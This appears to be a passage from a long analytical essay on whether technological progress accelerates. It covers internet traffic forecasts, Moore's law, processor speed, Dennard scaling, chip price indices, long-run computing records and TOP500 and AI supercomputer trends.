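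Coffman and Odlyzko found that traffic growth had been remarkably steady since 1997, so a sudden slowdown did not cause the crash. At Telstra, Australia's largest carrier, internet traffic doubled almost exactly every year from November 1997 to November 2000. Investors had discovered that traffic was growing much more slowly than they had counted on.

It is harder to say how much of the overbuilding the 100-day claim caused. Odlyzko called it "the clincher, the myth that justified all of the other excesses", and Hundt said in 2002 that markets had believed it completely. But Cleland argued in testimony to a US House committee (*Global Crossing's Bankruptcy*, 2002) that government policy had fuelled unrealistic expectations. Analysts in Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber optic firms* (2002) blamed carriers that pursued growth at all costs, and some doubted that there was a glut, since most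 routes between big cities were filling up.

Kevin Werbach, a former official at the Federal Communications Commission, told Dreazen that nobody had forced companies to build so many redundant networks. More than a dozen companies were building for many of the same customers, which could have produced a glut even if they had forecast total traffic accurately. The claim helped executives such as Crowe justify these networks to investors, but nobody has shown how much less the companies would have built without it.

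### Slower growth in traffic and capacity

Coffman and Odlyzko, the best-known sceptics, were right about the burst but overestimated the growth that followed. In 1998 they saw no reason to expect a slowdown in the next decade, and in 2001 they still thought that yearly doubling could last until 2010. They reported, however, that traffic growth at some companies was already slowing towards a doubling every 18 to 24 months. Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks* (2015) puts typical growth in North American internet traffic since the late 1990s at close to 60% a year, a doubling every 18 months. Rates for individual networks and regions ranged from 20% to 90%. Over ten years, yearly doubling gives nine times as much traffic as growth of 60% a year.

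Fibre capacity slowed for physical reasons. An erbium amplifier strengthens only a limited band of colours. Once engineers had filled that band, they had to fit more data into each part of it. The information theorist Claude Shannon had shown in 1948 how much is possible:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)

If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, each hertz of bandwidth can carry at most 6.7 bits per second. Doubling the signal raises this to only 7.7. In a fibre, a stronger signal carries less data beyond a certain power, because intense light changes how the glass bends light and the colours start to distort one another.

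In Gazettabyte's *Optical transmission's era of rapid capacity growth*, Kim Roberts, an engineer at the equipment maker Ciena, says that doubling the data rate of one colour from 100 to 200 billion bits per second, with otherwise identical technology, requires a signal-to-noise ratio about 2.9 times as high. The signal then travels only 500 to 700 kilometres before it needs regenerating, instead of 3,000 kilometres. By 2012, laboratory systems were close to the limit, and progress had "markedly slowed down", according to *Optical Networking Beyond WDM* (2012).

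Essiambre and Tkach expected a capacity shortage because traffic was on course to grow a hundredfold in a decade, far faster than the capacity of a fibre. In *Fiber-optic transmission and networking* (2018), Winzer, Neilson and Chraplyvy still saw "very significant technology scaling problems ahead". Carriers can get around the limit by using more fibres, and the boom had left them plenty. In 2002, only 2.7% of fibres were in use, which left about 36 idle for every one in service. But each additional fibre needs its own amplifiers, so this raises capacity without making it much cheaper, whereas WDM had also lowered the cost.

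## Processor speed and chip prices, from 1978

The speed of the fastest processors doubled about every three years until 1986, every 20 months until 2003, and then more and more slowly. The fast phase lasted 17 years, much longer than the similar phases for internet traffic and sequencing costs. Chip prices began falling faster in the mid-1990s. This lasted about seven years, and economists disagree about how much the decline slowed afterwards. The doubling time in Moore's law, the usual yardstick for both processor speed and chip prices, also lengthened.

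### Moore's revision of 1975

In 1965 Gordon Moore projected from five data points that the number of components on a chip would double every year. At that rate, a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975, according to the Computer History Museum. The forecast held up well, but when Moore (1975) reviewed it in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

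He reached this conclusion by splitting the growth since 1959 into its causes.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20x | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32x | 5.0 |
| Better circuit and device design | about 100x | 6.7 |
| Total | about 65,000x | 16 |

Moore called the third source "cleverness". Early chips used much of their surface for wiring and for gaps that isolated components, and designers had gradually filled that space with more components. The densest memory chips of 1975 had little space left to fill, so Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He saw no such limit ahead for larger chips or finer lines. Those two sources alone had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months, close to his new forecast.

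The yearly doubling was therefore partly catch-up growth, and Moore could see its end coming because he knew how much wasted space remained. His newer data also included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's page about his original article. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) reports that Moore insisted he had never given the popular figure of a doubling every 18 months.

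Sources disagree about how long the two-year doubling lasted. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) says it held for more than 50 years. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, date the start of a slowdown to around 2000 and find that Intel's chips were about 15-fold behind Moore's forecast by 2018. A later comparison found only a fivefold gap between the 20 billion transistors in Apple's M2, from 2022, and the 106 billion that Moore's law would have predicted from an Intel chip of about 2009. The growth from the Intel chip to the M2 amounts to a doubling roughly every three years, but the M2 is a laptop chip, and larger chips were on sale in 2022.

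### Processor performance since 1978

John Hennessy and David Patterson won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on processor design. Their textbook charts the highest score each year on a set of standard test programs, relative to the VAX-11/780, a 1978 computer. The latest version of the chart is in Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis (2026), *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, the first chapter of the seventh edition.

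| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | 9% | 8.0 years |

The doubling times in this section are calculated from the growth rates, because the printed doubling times do not always match those rates. For example, Hennessy and Patterson give a doubling time of 2.5 years for growth of 22% a year in the first period, but the correct figure is 3.5 years.

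Performance growth has slowed since 2015 (the last row), but by less than it first appeared. The previous edition of the chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), gave the rate as 3.5% a year, a doubling every 20 years. In their article, Hennessy and Patterson labelled this stretch of the chart "End of the Line". They had only two or three years of data after the bend. With seven years of data, the estimate rose to 9% a year. Performance had grown by more than 80% since 2015, compared with the 27% that the earlier rate implied.

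The scores since 2007 are harder to interpret because the fastest systems used software that automatically divides a program among several processors on the same chip. Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, removed this effect and found growth of about 21% a year after 2004, close to the textbook's 23%. Bill Dally of Nvidia put the figure lower, near 5%, and a graph by Chuck Moore of AMD suggested that single-processor speed had begun to fall.

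A different measure shows a gentler slowdown that began earlier. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) averages the scores of all the desktop processors introduced each year instead of taking the best. Performance grew 60% a year in the 1990s, 41% from 2000 to 2004 and 29% from 2004 to 2013. The last figure comes from a test that runs several copies of a task at once, which favors chips with several cores.

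A forecaster in 2003 had 17 years of steady growth to extrapolate, or about ten doublings. For the 19 years to 2022, the textbook's growth rates give:

| Assumed growth from 2003 | Increase by 2022 |
|---|---|
| 52% a year, as in 1986–2003 | about 2,850x |
| 25% a year, as before 1986 | about 70x |
| Actual | about 15x |

In 2003, processors were about 25 times as fast as the old trend would have made them. By 2022, they were only about five times as fast. Extending the fast phase from 2003 gives a forecast for 2022 that is almost 200 times too high, and assuming a return to the old rate gives one nearly five times too high.

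### Why growth sped up in 1986

A processor works in steps called clock cycles, and the time it takes to run a program is

time = instructions in the program × cycles per instruction × time per cycle

Most computers of the 1970s had large sets of complicated instructions. A small program inside the processor translated each one into simpler steps. John Cocke and his colleagues at IBM found that some programs ran up to three times faster if they used only the simple instructions. In the early 1980s, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford built chips that had only simple instructions, a design called RISC (reduced instruction set computer). Engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which made the VAX, later compared the two approaches. Programs on the older kind of machine needed only 75% as many instructions, but each instruction took five to six times as many cycles. RISC chips were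 therefore about four times as fast.

A fourfold gain is only two doublings, so RISC alone can't account for 17 years of fast growth. But it freed space on the chip, and designers used some of it for caches, small and fast memories that hold recently used instructions and data. They also found ways for a processor to work on several instructions at once. In a pipeline, the processor starts one instruction before it has finished the previous one. Later chips could start several instructions in the same cycle. Intel, whose chips had complicated instructions, adopted the same techniques by translating those instructions into simple ones inside the processor.

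New processor designs also became easier to sell. Programmers had stopped writing in languages specific to one machine, and the Unix operating system ran on many kinds of machine, so customers could change processors without replacing all their software.

Faster clocks contributed the most. According to the 2019 edition of the textbook, clock speed grew less than 15% a year before 1986, almost 40% a year from 1986 to 2003, and less than 2% a year after that. At 40% a year, clock speed rises about 300-fold in 17 years. Performance rose about 1,200-fold over the same period, so the work per cycle increased about fourfold.

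Smaller transistors explain only part of the rise in clock speed. Halving a transistor's width roughly doubles its speed. Intel shrank the width of its chips' smallest features by 30% about every three years until 1994 and every two years after that. This alone would have increased clock speed by 13% a year, and later by 21%. Designers got much of the rest by dividing instructions into more, shorter steps. They also let chips use more power. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) shows that power per chip rose exponentially for years alongside clock speed, which could not continue for long in a desktop computer.

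### Dennard scaling and its end

In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard observed that smaller transistors could be faster without making a chip hotter. The power a transistor uses when it switches depends on three things, as Hennessy (2020) sets out in a talk on future processors:

power = frequency × capacitance × voltage²

Capacitance is the amount of charge the transistor needs per volt. If engineers make everything 30% smaller, capacitance falls by 30%, the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often, and it can work at a 30% lower voltage. The second column of the table gives the result, and the third shows what happens if the voltage has to stay the same.

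| Change per generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Capacitance | 0.7x | 0.7x |
| Voltage | 0.7x | 1x |
| Power per transistor | 0.5x | 1x |
| Area per transistor | 0.5x | 0.5x |
| Power per unit of area | 1x | 2x |

While the voltage kept falling, each generation of chips put twice as many transistors in the same area, ran them faster and used the same total power. Once the voltage stopped falling, the same changes doubled the heat from each square millimetre. Five generations would have increased it 32-fold. Even at a constant frequency, the heat would have risen about 1.4-fold per generation.

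The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current. A transistor is a switch that turns on above a certain threshold voltage. To run a chip at a lower voltage without slowing it down, engineers have to lower the threshold too, but then more current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. Leakage rises roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt taken off the threshold. The increase hardly matters when the leakage is tiny, but after enough reductions, leakage accounts for a large part of the power the chip uses.

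Hennessy and colleagues date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. In their 2019 article, Hennessy and Patterson say it slowed significantly in 2007 and faded to almost nothing by 2012. Chips were already close to the limit of what a fan could cool, so clock speeds stalled before the scaling had fully ended. A 2003 processor ran at about 3 GHz, or 3 billion cycles per second. At 40% growth a year, a 2022 processor would have run at about 1,800 GHz. The fastest processor on the textbook's chart reaches 5.1 GHz, and only for short periods.

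Working on more instructions at once was also becoming less productive. About a quarter of a program's instructions are branches, where the next step depends on a result the processor may not have yet. A chip with 60 instructions in progress has to predict the outcome of about 15 branches, and a wrong prediction wastes the work that follows it. To keep the waste to 10%, it would have to predict each branch correctly 99.3% of the time (0.993¹⁵ ≈ 0.9), and few programs are that predictable. In tests on an Intel Core i7, an average of 19% of instructions were wasted.

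### More processors, then specialised ones

In 2004 Intel cancelled its projects to build faster single processors and turned to putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. A slower core uses much less energy per calculation, so two of them can do more work than one fast core on the same power. But programmers have to divide the work between cores, and some of it must happen in sequence. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a share s of the work is sequential, then n cores speed up a program by

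speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If 10% of a program's work must run sequentially, 8 cores make it 4.7 times as fast, 64 cores make it 8.8 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. The textbook attributes the slower growth after 2011 partly to this limit, known as Amdahl's law. The cores also share one power budget, so chips have to slow down or switch some cores off to avoid overheating.

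Chips designed for one kind of calculation have avoided much of this slowdown. Since 2015, Google has used its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) to run neural networks, which need huge numbers of independent multiplications that do not have to be very precise. The TPU does 65,536 low-precision multiplications per cycle, about 100 times as many as a general-purpose core. On six typical Google tasks, it was 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor and used less than half the power.

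The textbook's chart covers general-purpose processors, so specialised chips barely affect it. While general-purpose processors were improving by about 10% a year, the chips used to train AI models were improving by about 40% a year. Engineers could give up generality to get more speed, so progress continued in the calculations that mattered most for AI despite the slowdown in general-purpose processors.

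### The speed-up in chip prices

Chip prices began to fall faster in the mid-1990s, while processor performance was already growing quickly. In 2001 the economist Dale Jorgenson drew attention to the faster price decline and linked it to a shorter technology cycle. This cycle is the time chipmakers take to make the smallest features 30% narrower, which halves the area of a component. For Intel's processors, it shortened from 2.9 years before 1994 to 1.9 years afterwards.

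Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2008), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, tested whether the changes in price trends were more than noise. They adjusted prices for quality, so a chip that is twice as good at the same price counts as cheaper, and used a statistical test to identify the break dates. For microprocessors, they found breaks in 1994 and 2001.

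| Microprocessor prices | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1994 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1994–2001 | 63% | 8 months |
| 2001–2004 | 40% | 16 months |

The technology cycle did not shorten enough to explain why the halving time fell from 23 months to 8. If a square centimetre of chip always cost the same to make, the cost of a transistor would halve once per cycle. Shortening the cycle from 2.9 years to 1.9 would then increase the annual decline from 21% to 31%, but the actual increase was from 30% to 63%. The timing is uncertain too. One edition of the industry's technology roadmap moved the start of the shorter cycle to 1998, several years after prices began to fall faster.

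Profit margins explain some of the gap. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors had shrunk substantially, and several economists pointed to stronger competition from AMD. In the later study, however, the price per transistor accounts for only about a quarter of the faster fall in microprocessor prices. Aizcorbe and her coauthors thought most of the rest reflected better designs, such as chips with caches, and buyers willing to pay more for speed as the internet and graphics-heavy programs spread.

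After 2001, prices fell more slowly, although the technology cycle did not lengthen. Intel's markups recovered from a low in 2001, which held prices up. Its production cost per transistor for its most advanced chips fell by a steady 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. Using prices to measure technology would therefore show a large acceleration and then a large slowdown, but the technology had sped up modestly and stayed at the faster pace.

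### Did prices almost stop falling?

The official US price index for microprocessors later showed a much sharper slowdown. According to Byrne and colleagues, the index fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, 26% a year from 2004 to 2009, and only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Its halving time lengthened from 13 months to 11 years.

They argue that most of this is measurement error. The official index tracks the price of each model from one period to the next. That worked while Intel cut the prices of older chips when better ones arrived. It did this within a year for every desktop model introduced in 2000 and 2001, but for only about 20% of new models by 2010–2012. Suppose a chip costs $300 two years in a row, and in the second year Intel also sells one that is 70% faster for $300. The official method shows no change in price, even though buyers now pay 41% less for the same performance.

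Byrne and colleagues instead estimated how price varies with performance across different chips, using only prices from each model's first year on sale. By this method, prices fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, halving every 15 months. A simpler calculation supports their criticism of the official index. The list price of new desktop chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and their performance rose 29% a year from 2004, so the price of a given amount of performance fell about 31% a year. The official estimate of a 6% annual decline is hard to defend, but the true rate may be lower than 42%.

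The result depends on how one measures quality. When Byrne and colleagues used technical specifications such as clock speed and the number of cores instead of test scores, the fall in prices slowed sharply after 2004, much as in the official index. They regard this as a flaw in the specifications, since clock speed had stalled while chips kept getting faster in other ways. The economist Kenneth Flamm, who had used specifications in his own price index, doubted their suggestion that Intel might have been giving unrecorded discounts on older chips. He found that Intel's list prices moved with shop prices much as they always had. Byrne and colleagues replied that shop prices are no evidence of the deals large computer makers get, which only Intel knows.

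Even by their estimate, prices fell more slowly than in the late 1990s, when they halved every eight months. The shorter technology cycle lasted much longer than the fastest fall in prices. Intel kept to it for about 20 years, until its chief executive acknowledged in 2015 that the cycle had lengthened to about two and a half years.

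## Computing, storage and bandwidth over more than a century

Progress in hard disks, optical fibres and silicon processors sped up for some years and then slowed. But engineers have replaced whole technologies, such as mechanical calculators with vacuum tubes and vacuum tubes with transistors. A chart of the best machine of any kind at each date bends upward for more than a hundred years, which makes it the strongest case for lasting acceleration. Statistical tests on these long series reject exponential growth. However, the tested data end soon after 2000, and most of the doubling times have lengthened since. The main exception is the speed of the largest AI supercomputers, whose growth depends mostly on rising spending.

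### Six series of records

In 2006 Koh and Magee published data on how well machines store, transmit and process information. They compared machines by what they could do, so punch cards and optical disks belong to the same series.

| Task | Two measures of performance | Technologies, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Data per unit of volume, data per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
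| Transmission | Data per second, and the same relative to distance and cost | Single cables, coaxial cables, optical cables |
| Computing | Calculations per second, and the same per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers with vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee drew a straight line through each on a logarithmic chart and concluded that growth was roughly exponential.

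Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the same data in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. Like Koh and Magee, they used only machines that beat all earlier ones. This method suits historical data with many gaps because it requires a good history of only the best machines. Nagy and colleagues also adjusted all costs for inflation and dropped one computer from 2001 because Magee had confirmed that its figures were wrong.

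### A curve with one extra parameter

Nagy and colleagues fitted each series with the curve

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is the date, and α and β set the level and slope. The parameter λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary exponential e^(α + βt). A positive λ gives growth slower than exponential. A negative λ gives hyperbolic growth. Because the exponential is a special case, testing it comes down to asking whether the data allow λ to be zero.

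The doubling time at any moment is

doubling time = 0.693 × (1 + λ(α + βt)) ÷ β

so it changes by 0.693 × λ years every year. If λ is negative, the doubling time falls by the same amount each year until it reaches zero. The simple hyperbola has a λ of −1. Lifland and Jurkovic's curve for AI time horizons, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, corresponds to a λ of about −0.15.

The team also changed how the model treats errors. An ordinary straight-line fit assumes that each point's error is independent of the others. In these series, neighbouring records tended to fall on the same side of the line, perhaps because they came from the same technology. The new model allowed errors to be correlated, with a weaker correlation between records further apart in time. Without this change, a run of similar records would have looked like stronger evidence than it was.

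λ was negative in all six series, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero each time. The fitted doubling times were therefore shorter in 1950 than in 1900 and shorter again in 2000. The curves also implied dates when performance would become infinite, but Nagy and colleagues found the margins of error far too wide for those dates to mean anything.

They offered a possible explanation for the curve's shape. In their model, an innovation has many requirements, each finished at a random time, and arrives when the last one is done. Probability theory gives three possible patterns for the date of that last step. If there is a latest possible date, λ is negative and performance goes to infinity as that date approaches. The other two patterns give exponential growth and slower growth. The explanation also depends on the assumption that a technology's cost depends on how surprising its arrival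 date is, which they didn't test against real costs.

### Several curves fit better than an exponential

A negative λ means only that the hyperbola fits better than an exponential, not that growth was hyperbolic. Nagy and colleagues therefore also tried a piecewise exponential, with a single break at whatever date fitted best, and a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. The double exponential's doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

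The piecewise exponential scored better than the hyperbola on BIC, the measure that Epoch AI later used for training compute, in five of the six series (all but bandwidth). The hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four. All these differences were too small to establish which curve fits best.

A separate test rejected the plain exponential in favour of the piecewise one in all six series. Its p-values are probably somewhat too small, because the researchers searched for the best break date, and some date will fit fairly well by chance. The test of λ doesn't have this problem, so the evidence against the plain exponential doesn't depend on the piecewise fit.

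The researchers expected the piecewise curve to forecast poorly, because if a model allows one change of trend, there is no reason to rule out another. They also quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson, who warned that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". The smooth curves have the same weakness. All four fit the past closely but diverge enormously within a few decades, and the researchers acknowledged that a good fit to past data is an unreliable guide to the future.

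The dates of the data are also a problem. The paper appeared in 2011, but its data came from a collection published in 2006. The series therefore include almost nothing from after around 2002 or 2003, when growth in disk density, fibre capacity and processor performance all slowed. They end when growth was at or near its fastest, which favours curves that bend upward.

### One break around 1944, or more

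In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus assembled data on 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers and supercomputers of 2006. He interpreted the history of computing as having changed sharply around the Second World War. One unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a unit fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

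Early progress was slow. The best machines before World War II were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with pencil and paper. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best local operator of an electric calculator in four of five events.

Nordhaus searched for the year when the trend changed most and found 1944, although he could not rule out neighbouring years. He also estimated a separate rate for each decade after 1945. The halving times below follow from those rates.

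| Period | Fall in the cost of computing per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 38 months |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

The halving time lengthened for four decades after the war, dropped suddenly around 1985, and then lengthened slightly. None of the smooth accelerating curves has this shape. The second break is as statistically clear as the first, but its date is approximate because Nordhaus only allowed breaks at ten-year intervals. It is close to 1986, when the performance of the fastest processors began to grow faster.

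Some of the slowdown before 1985 may come from a change in the sample. The typical computer in the 1980s data had half as much fast memory as the typical one from the 1970s, probably because the data now included cheap personal computers as well as large machines. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

The figures before 1945 are much less reliable than the later ones. Nordhaus found reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates of how fast early machines worked differ by as much as a factor of three. To check whether errors had built up in the later figures as he linked one performance test to the next, he had a colleague time 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell computer. The computer ran at 470 billion times the speed of hand calculation, compared with 410 billion on his index.

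In *What Next?*, Jim Gray (1999), a database researcher at Microsoft, divided the same history into three periods of exponential growth. He found that computing per dollar had doubled every 7 years before transistors, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year since 1985. Unlike Nordhaus, he showed no slowdown between 1945 and 1985, and he expected the yearly doubling to last at least several more years.

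Gray and Nordhaus disagree widely about the years before the war, perhaps partly because Gray divided performance by the price of the machine, whereas Nordhaus also tried to count operating costs, including labour. For an adding machine, the clerk's wages could easily outweigh the price of the hardware, so a better machine would lower the total cost less. Even so, errors in the early data are unlikely to have created the acceleration. If one end of a 50-year series with a seven-year doubling time is wrong by a factor of three, the true doubling time is still between about 6 and 9 years, far longer than any after the war.

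### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil drew the opposite conclusion from similar data. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers and saw a smooth upward bend. By his account, the doubling time was three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and about one year by 2001.

Ray Kurzweil argued that each method of computing improves exponentially until it nears its limits, and then a new method takes over. He counted five methods in the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to become the sixth method.

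A simple model in the essay explains why growth should keep speeding up. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount people spend on computing. Kurzweil assumed that

V = a × W

growth in W per year = b × N × V

where a and b are constants. Better computers help engineers learn how to build still better ones. Combining the two lines, V grows at a rate of a × b × N per year. If spending is constant, that rate is constant, and growth is exponential. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and V follows a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay is a different curve, the exponential of t squared, but the equations do lead to a double exponential.)

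In this model, the feedback from better computers produces only ordinary exponential growth. All of the acceleration comes from spending, but the increase in spending that the model implies is far too small. The growth rate in the curve that Kurzweil fitted to his data rises 3.4-fold over a century, so spending should have risen 3.4-fold as well. By Nordhaus's estimates, the production of calculating machines alone rose more than 100-fold between the 1890s and the 1910s, when the cost of computing hardly fell.

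The curve might forecast well even if the explanation behind it is wrong. It gives a specific doubling time for any date, shown below alongside a hyperbola with the same doubling times in 1900 and 2000.

| Year | Kurzweil's double exponential | Hyperbola with the same 1900 and 2000 values |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 4.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 2000 | 14 months | 14 months |
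| 2010 | 13 months | 11 months |
| 2020 | 11 months | 7.5 months |
| About 2042 | 9 months | zero |

The two curves are hard to tell apart until 2010. Both imply a doubling time of under a year by 2020, while Gray's last exponential implies that it would still be one year.

The underlying data are also hard to check. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, reported that it could not find the sources for a later version of Kurzweil's chart or tell whether he had adjusted the prices for inflation.

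### Why a series of records bends upward

A long series can accelerate even if no single technology in it does. Magee and his colleagues later studied technologies individually. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes their data on 73 performance measures in 28 technologies. All the measures grew exponentially, but at very different rates. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), which builds on this work, argues that individual technologies improve at constant yearly rates over the long term.

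Data transmission shows how constant rates can add up to an accelerating record. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), which reviews the same research, gives growth of 14% a year for electrical transmission and 65% for optical transmission. Suppose that an optical cable is a thousand times worse than an electrical one when it first appears:

- Lead of the electrical cable: 1,000x
- Gain on it each year: 1.65 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 1.44x
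- Time to catch up: log(1,000) ÷ log(1.44) ≈ 19 years

After 19 years, the record passes from the electrical cable to the optical cable. The record's doubling time drops from about five years to 17 months, although neither technology has sped up.

On a logarithmic chart, each of these technologies is a straight line, and the record follows whichever line is highest. A technology that grows more slowly than the record-holder can never overtake it, so the record can only become steeper. If technologies grow at constant rates, any series of records that covers several of them will be superexponential, even if nothing links one technology to the next.

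This makes the result from Nagy and colleagues less surprising, and less useful for forecasting. The long-run acceleration depended on how often a faster technology arrived, and only a few arrived in each series. The doubling time stops shrinking when no faster successor arrives, and it lengthens if improvement in the current technology slows, as has happened with disks, fibres and processors. Constant-rate models do not allow for that slowdown.

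Kurzweil was partly right about successors, because chips designed for AI kept improving quickly after general-purpose processors stalled. But the acceleration could continue only if these chips improved faster than processors had before 2003, and they have improved more slowly.

### Supercomputers since 1993

The TOP500 list extends the record of computing speed beyond Koh and Magee's data. Twice a year since 1993, it has ranked the world's 500 largest computer installations (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, 2015). The ranking is based on how many operations per second each performs on a standard arithmetic test.

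TOP500 (2018) gives the speeds for June 1993 and June 2018. eWeek's *China's Tianhe-2 Still World's Fastest Supercomputer* and Nordhaus give figures for years in between.

| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest computer | 13 months (1993–2006) | 16 months (2006–2018) |
| 500th-fastest computer | 13 months (1994–2008) | 19 months (2009–2014) |
| All 500 combined | 14 months (1993–2013) | 24 months (2013–2018) |

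All three measures have a longer doubling time in the later period, whereas a hyperbola or double exponential would have a shorter one in every later period. The combined speed was 1.2 billion billion operations per second in June 2018, but it would have reached about 4 billion billion by then if it had kept doubling every 14 months after November 2013.

Growth slowed at the bottom of the list about five years before it slowed in the combined speed of all the computers. A few very large installations kept the combined speed growing until mid-2013, when there were too few new ones at the top to offset the slower growth below. In June 2014, The Register (2014) quoted the editors as saying that overall growth was "at a historical low". According to The Next Platform, the slowdown looked permanent by the June 2019 list, and even the fastest computers seemed to be levelling off slightly.

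Growth at the bottom of the TOP500 list weakened around the 2008 recession and did not recover. Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's editors, blamed the end of Dennard scaling, which had also slowed ordinary processors. This explanation loosely fits the timing, since the scaling broke down a few years earlier and adding cores to each chip could have compensated for a while. TOP500 said on its website that it had found no definitive cause. It noted that the list's combined speed had once grown somewhat faster than Moore's law because buyers were getting better chips and putting more of them in each machine.

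Growth in the speed of the fastest computer slowed the least and was close to exponential over 25 years. But even that growth was slower than Kurzweil expected. He wrote that IBM's Blue Gene would perform a million billion calculations per second by 2005. In November 2006, Blue Gene/L led the list with 0.28 million billion. He also expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the human brain, 20 million billion calculations per second, by 2010. That would have required the top speed to grow 71-fold from Blue Gene/L's in about four years, doubling every 8 months.

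### AI supercomputers and the price of computing

The largest computers built for AI have improved much faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading systems has grown 2.5x a year, doubling every nine months. That doubling time is shorter than in any period of the TOP500 list, and close to what extrapolating the accelerating curves would have given.

The AI figures count operations on 16-bit numbers, while the TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, which take more work. Gray's measure of performance accounts for this by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a 16-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 64-bit one. This adjustment lowers the AI series relative to the TOP500 but doesn't change its growth rate, since all the AI figures use 16-bit precision.

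Spending matters more. The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 1.9x a year, which leaves much less growth in performance per dollar:

- Performance: 2.5x a year, or 1.32 doublings
- Hardware cost: 1.9x a year, or 0.93 doublings
- Performance per dollar: 2.5 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.3x a year, or 0.40 doublings

About 70% of the growth, measured in doublings, came from higher spending. The most powerful system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. That is 140 times the $50 million list price that Nordhaus gives for IBM's standard supercomputer in 2002, without adjusting for inflation.

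Performance per dollar doubled only about every 30 months. Epoch AI's estimate for the compute available per dollar, 1.35x a year, gives a similar doubling time of 28 months. Prices can mislead because they also depend on chipmakers' profits, as they did for Intel's processors. But performance per watt doesn't depend on profits, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that it grew 1.34x a year, almost entirely because of more efficient chips. Together, these figures suggest the technology itself has been improving by about a third each year.

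Recent growth in computing per dollar for AI hardware, at 1.3x a year, is well below the rates that the long-run curves implied for the 2020s. Over the ten years from 2015, computing per dollar would grow about 1,500-fold under Kurzweil's formula, but about 15-fold at 1.3x a year. The 30-month doubling time is also longer than in any of Nordhaus's periods since 1945 except 1975–1985. The comparison is imperfect because his data cover complete computers of many kinds and the recent figures cover AI hardware, but only a very large error would hide an acceleration.

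The slowdown in price-performance came years after clock speeds levelled off. MIRI extended Koh and Magee's series for computing per dollar with prices of newer processors, and the series still looked exponential in 2014, about a decade after the levelling off. However, there was no sign that the doubling time was still shrinking.

Storage and transmission did worse, as growth in disk density nearly stopped and growth in fibre capacity slowed. A full update of the six series would need to include flash memory, which may have kept storage per unit of volume growing faster than it did on disks.

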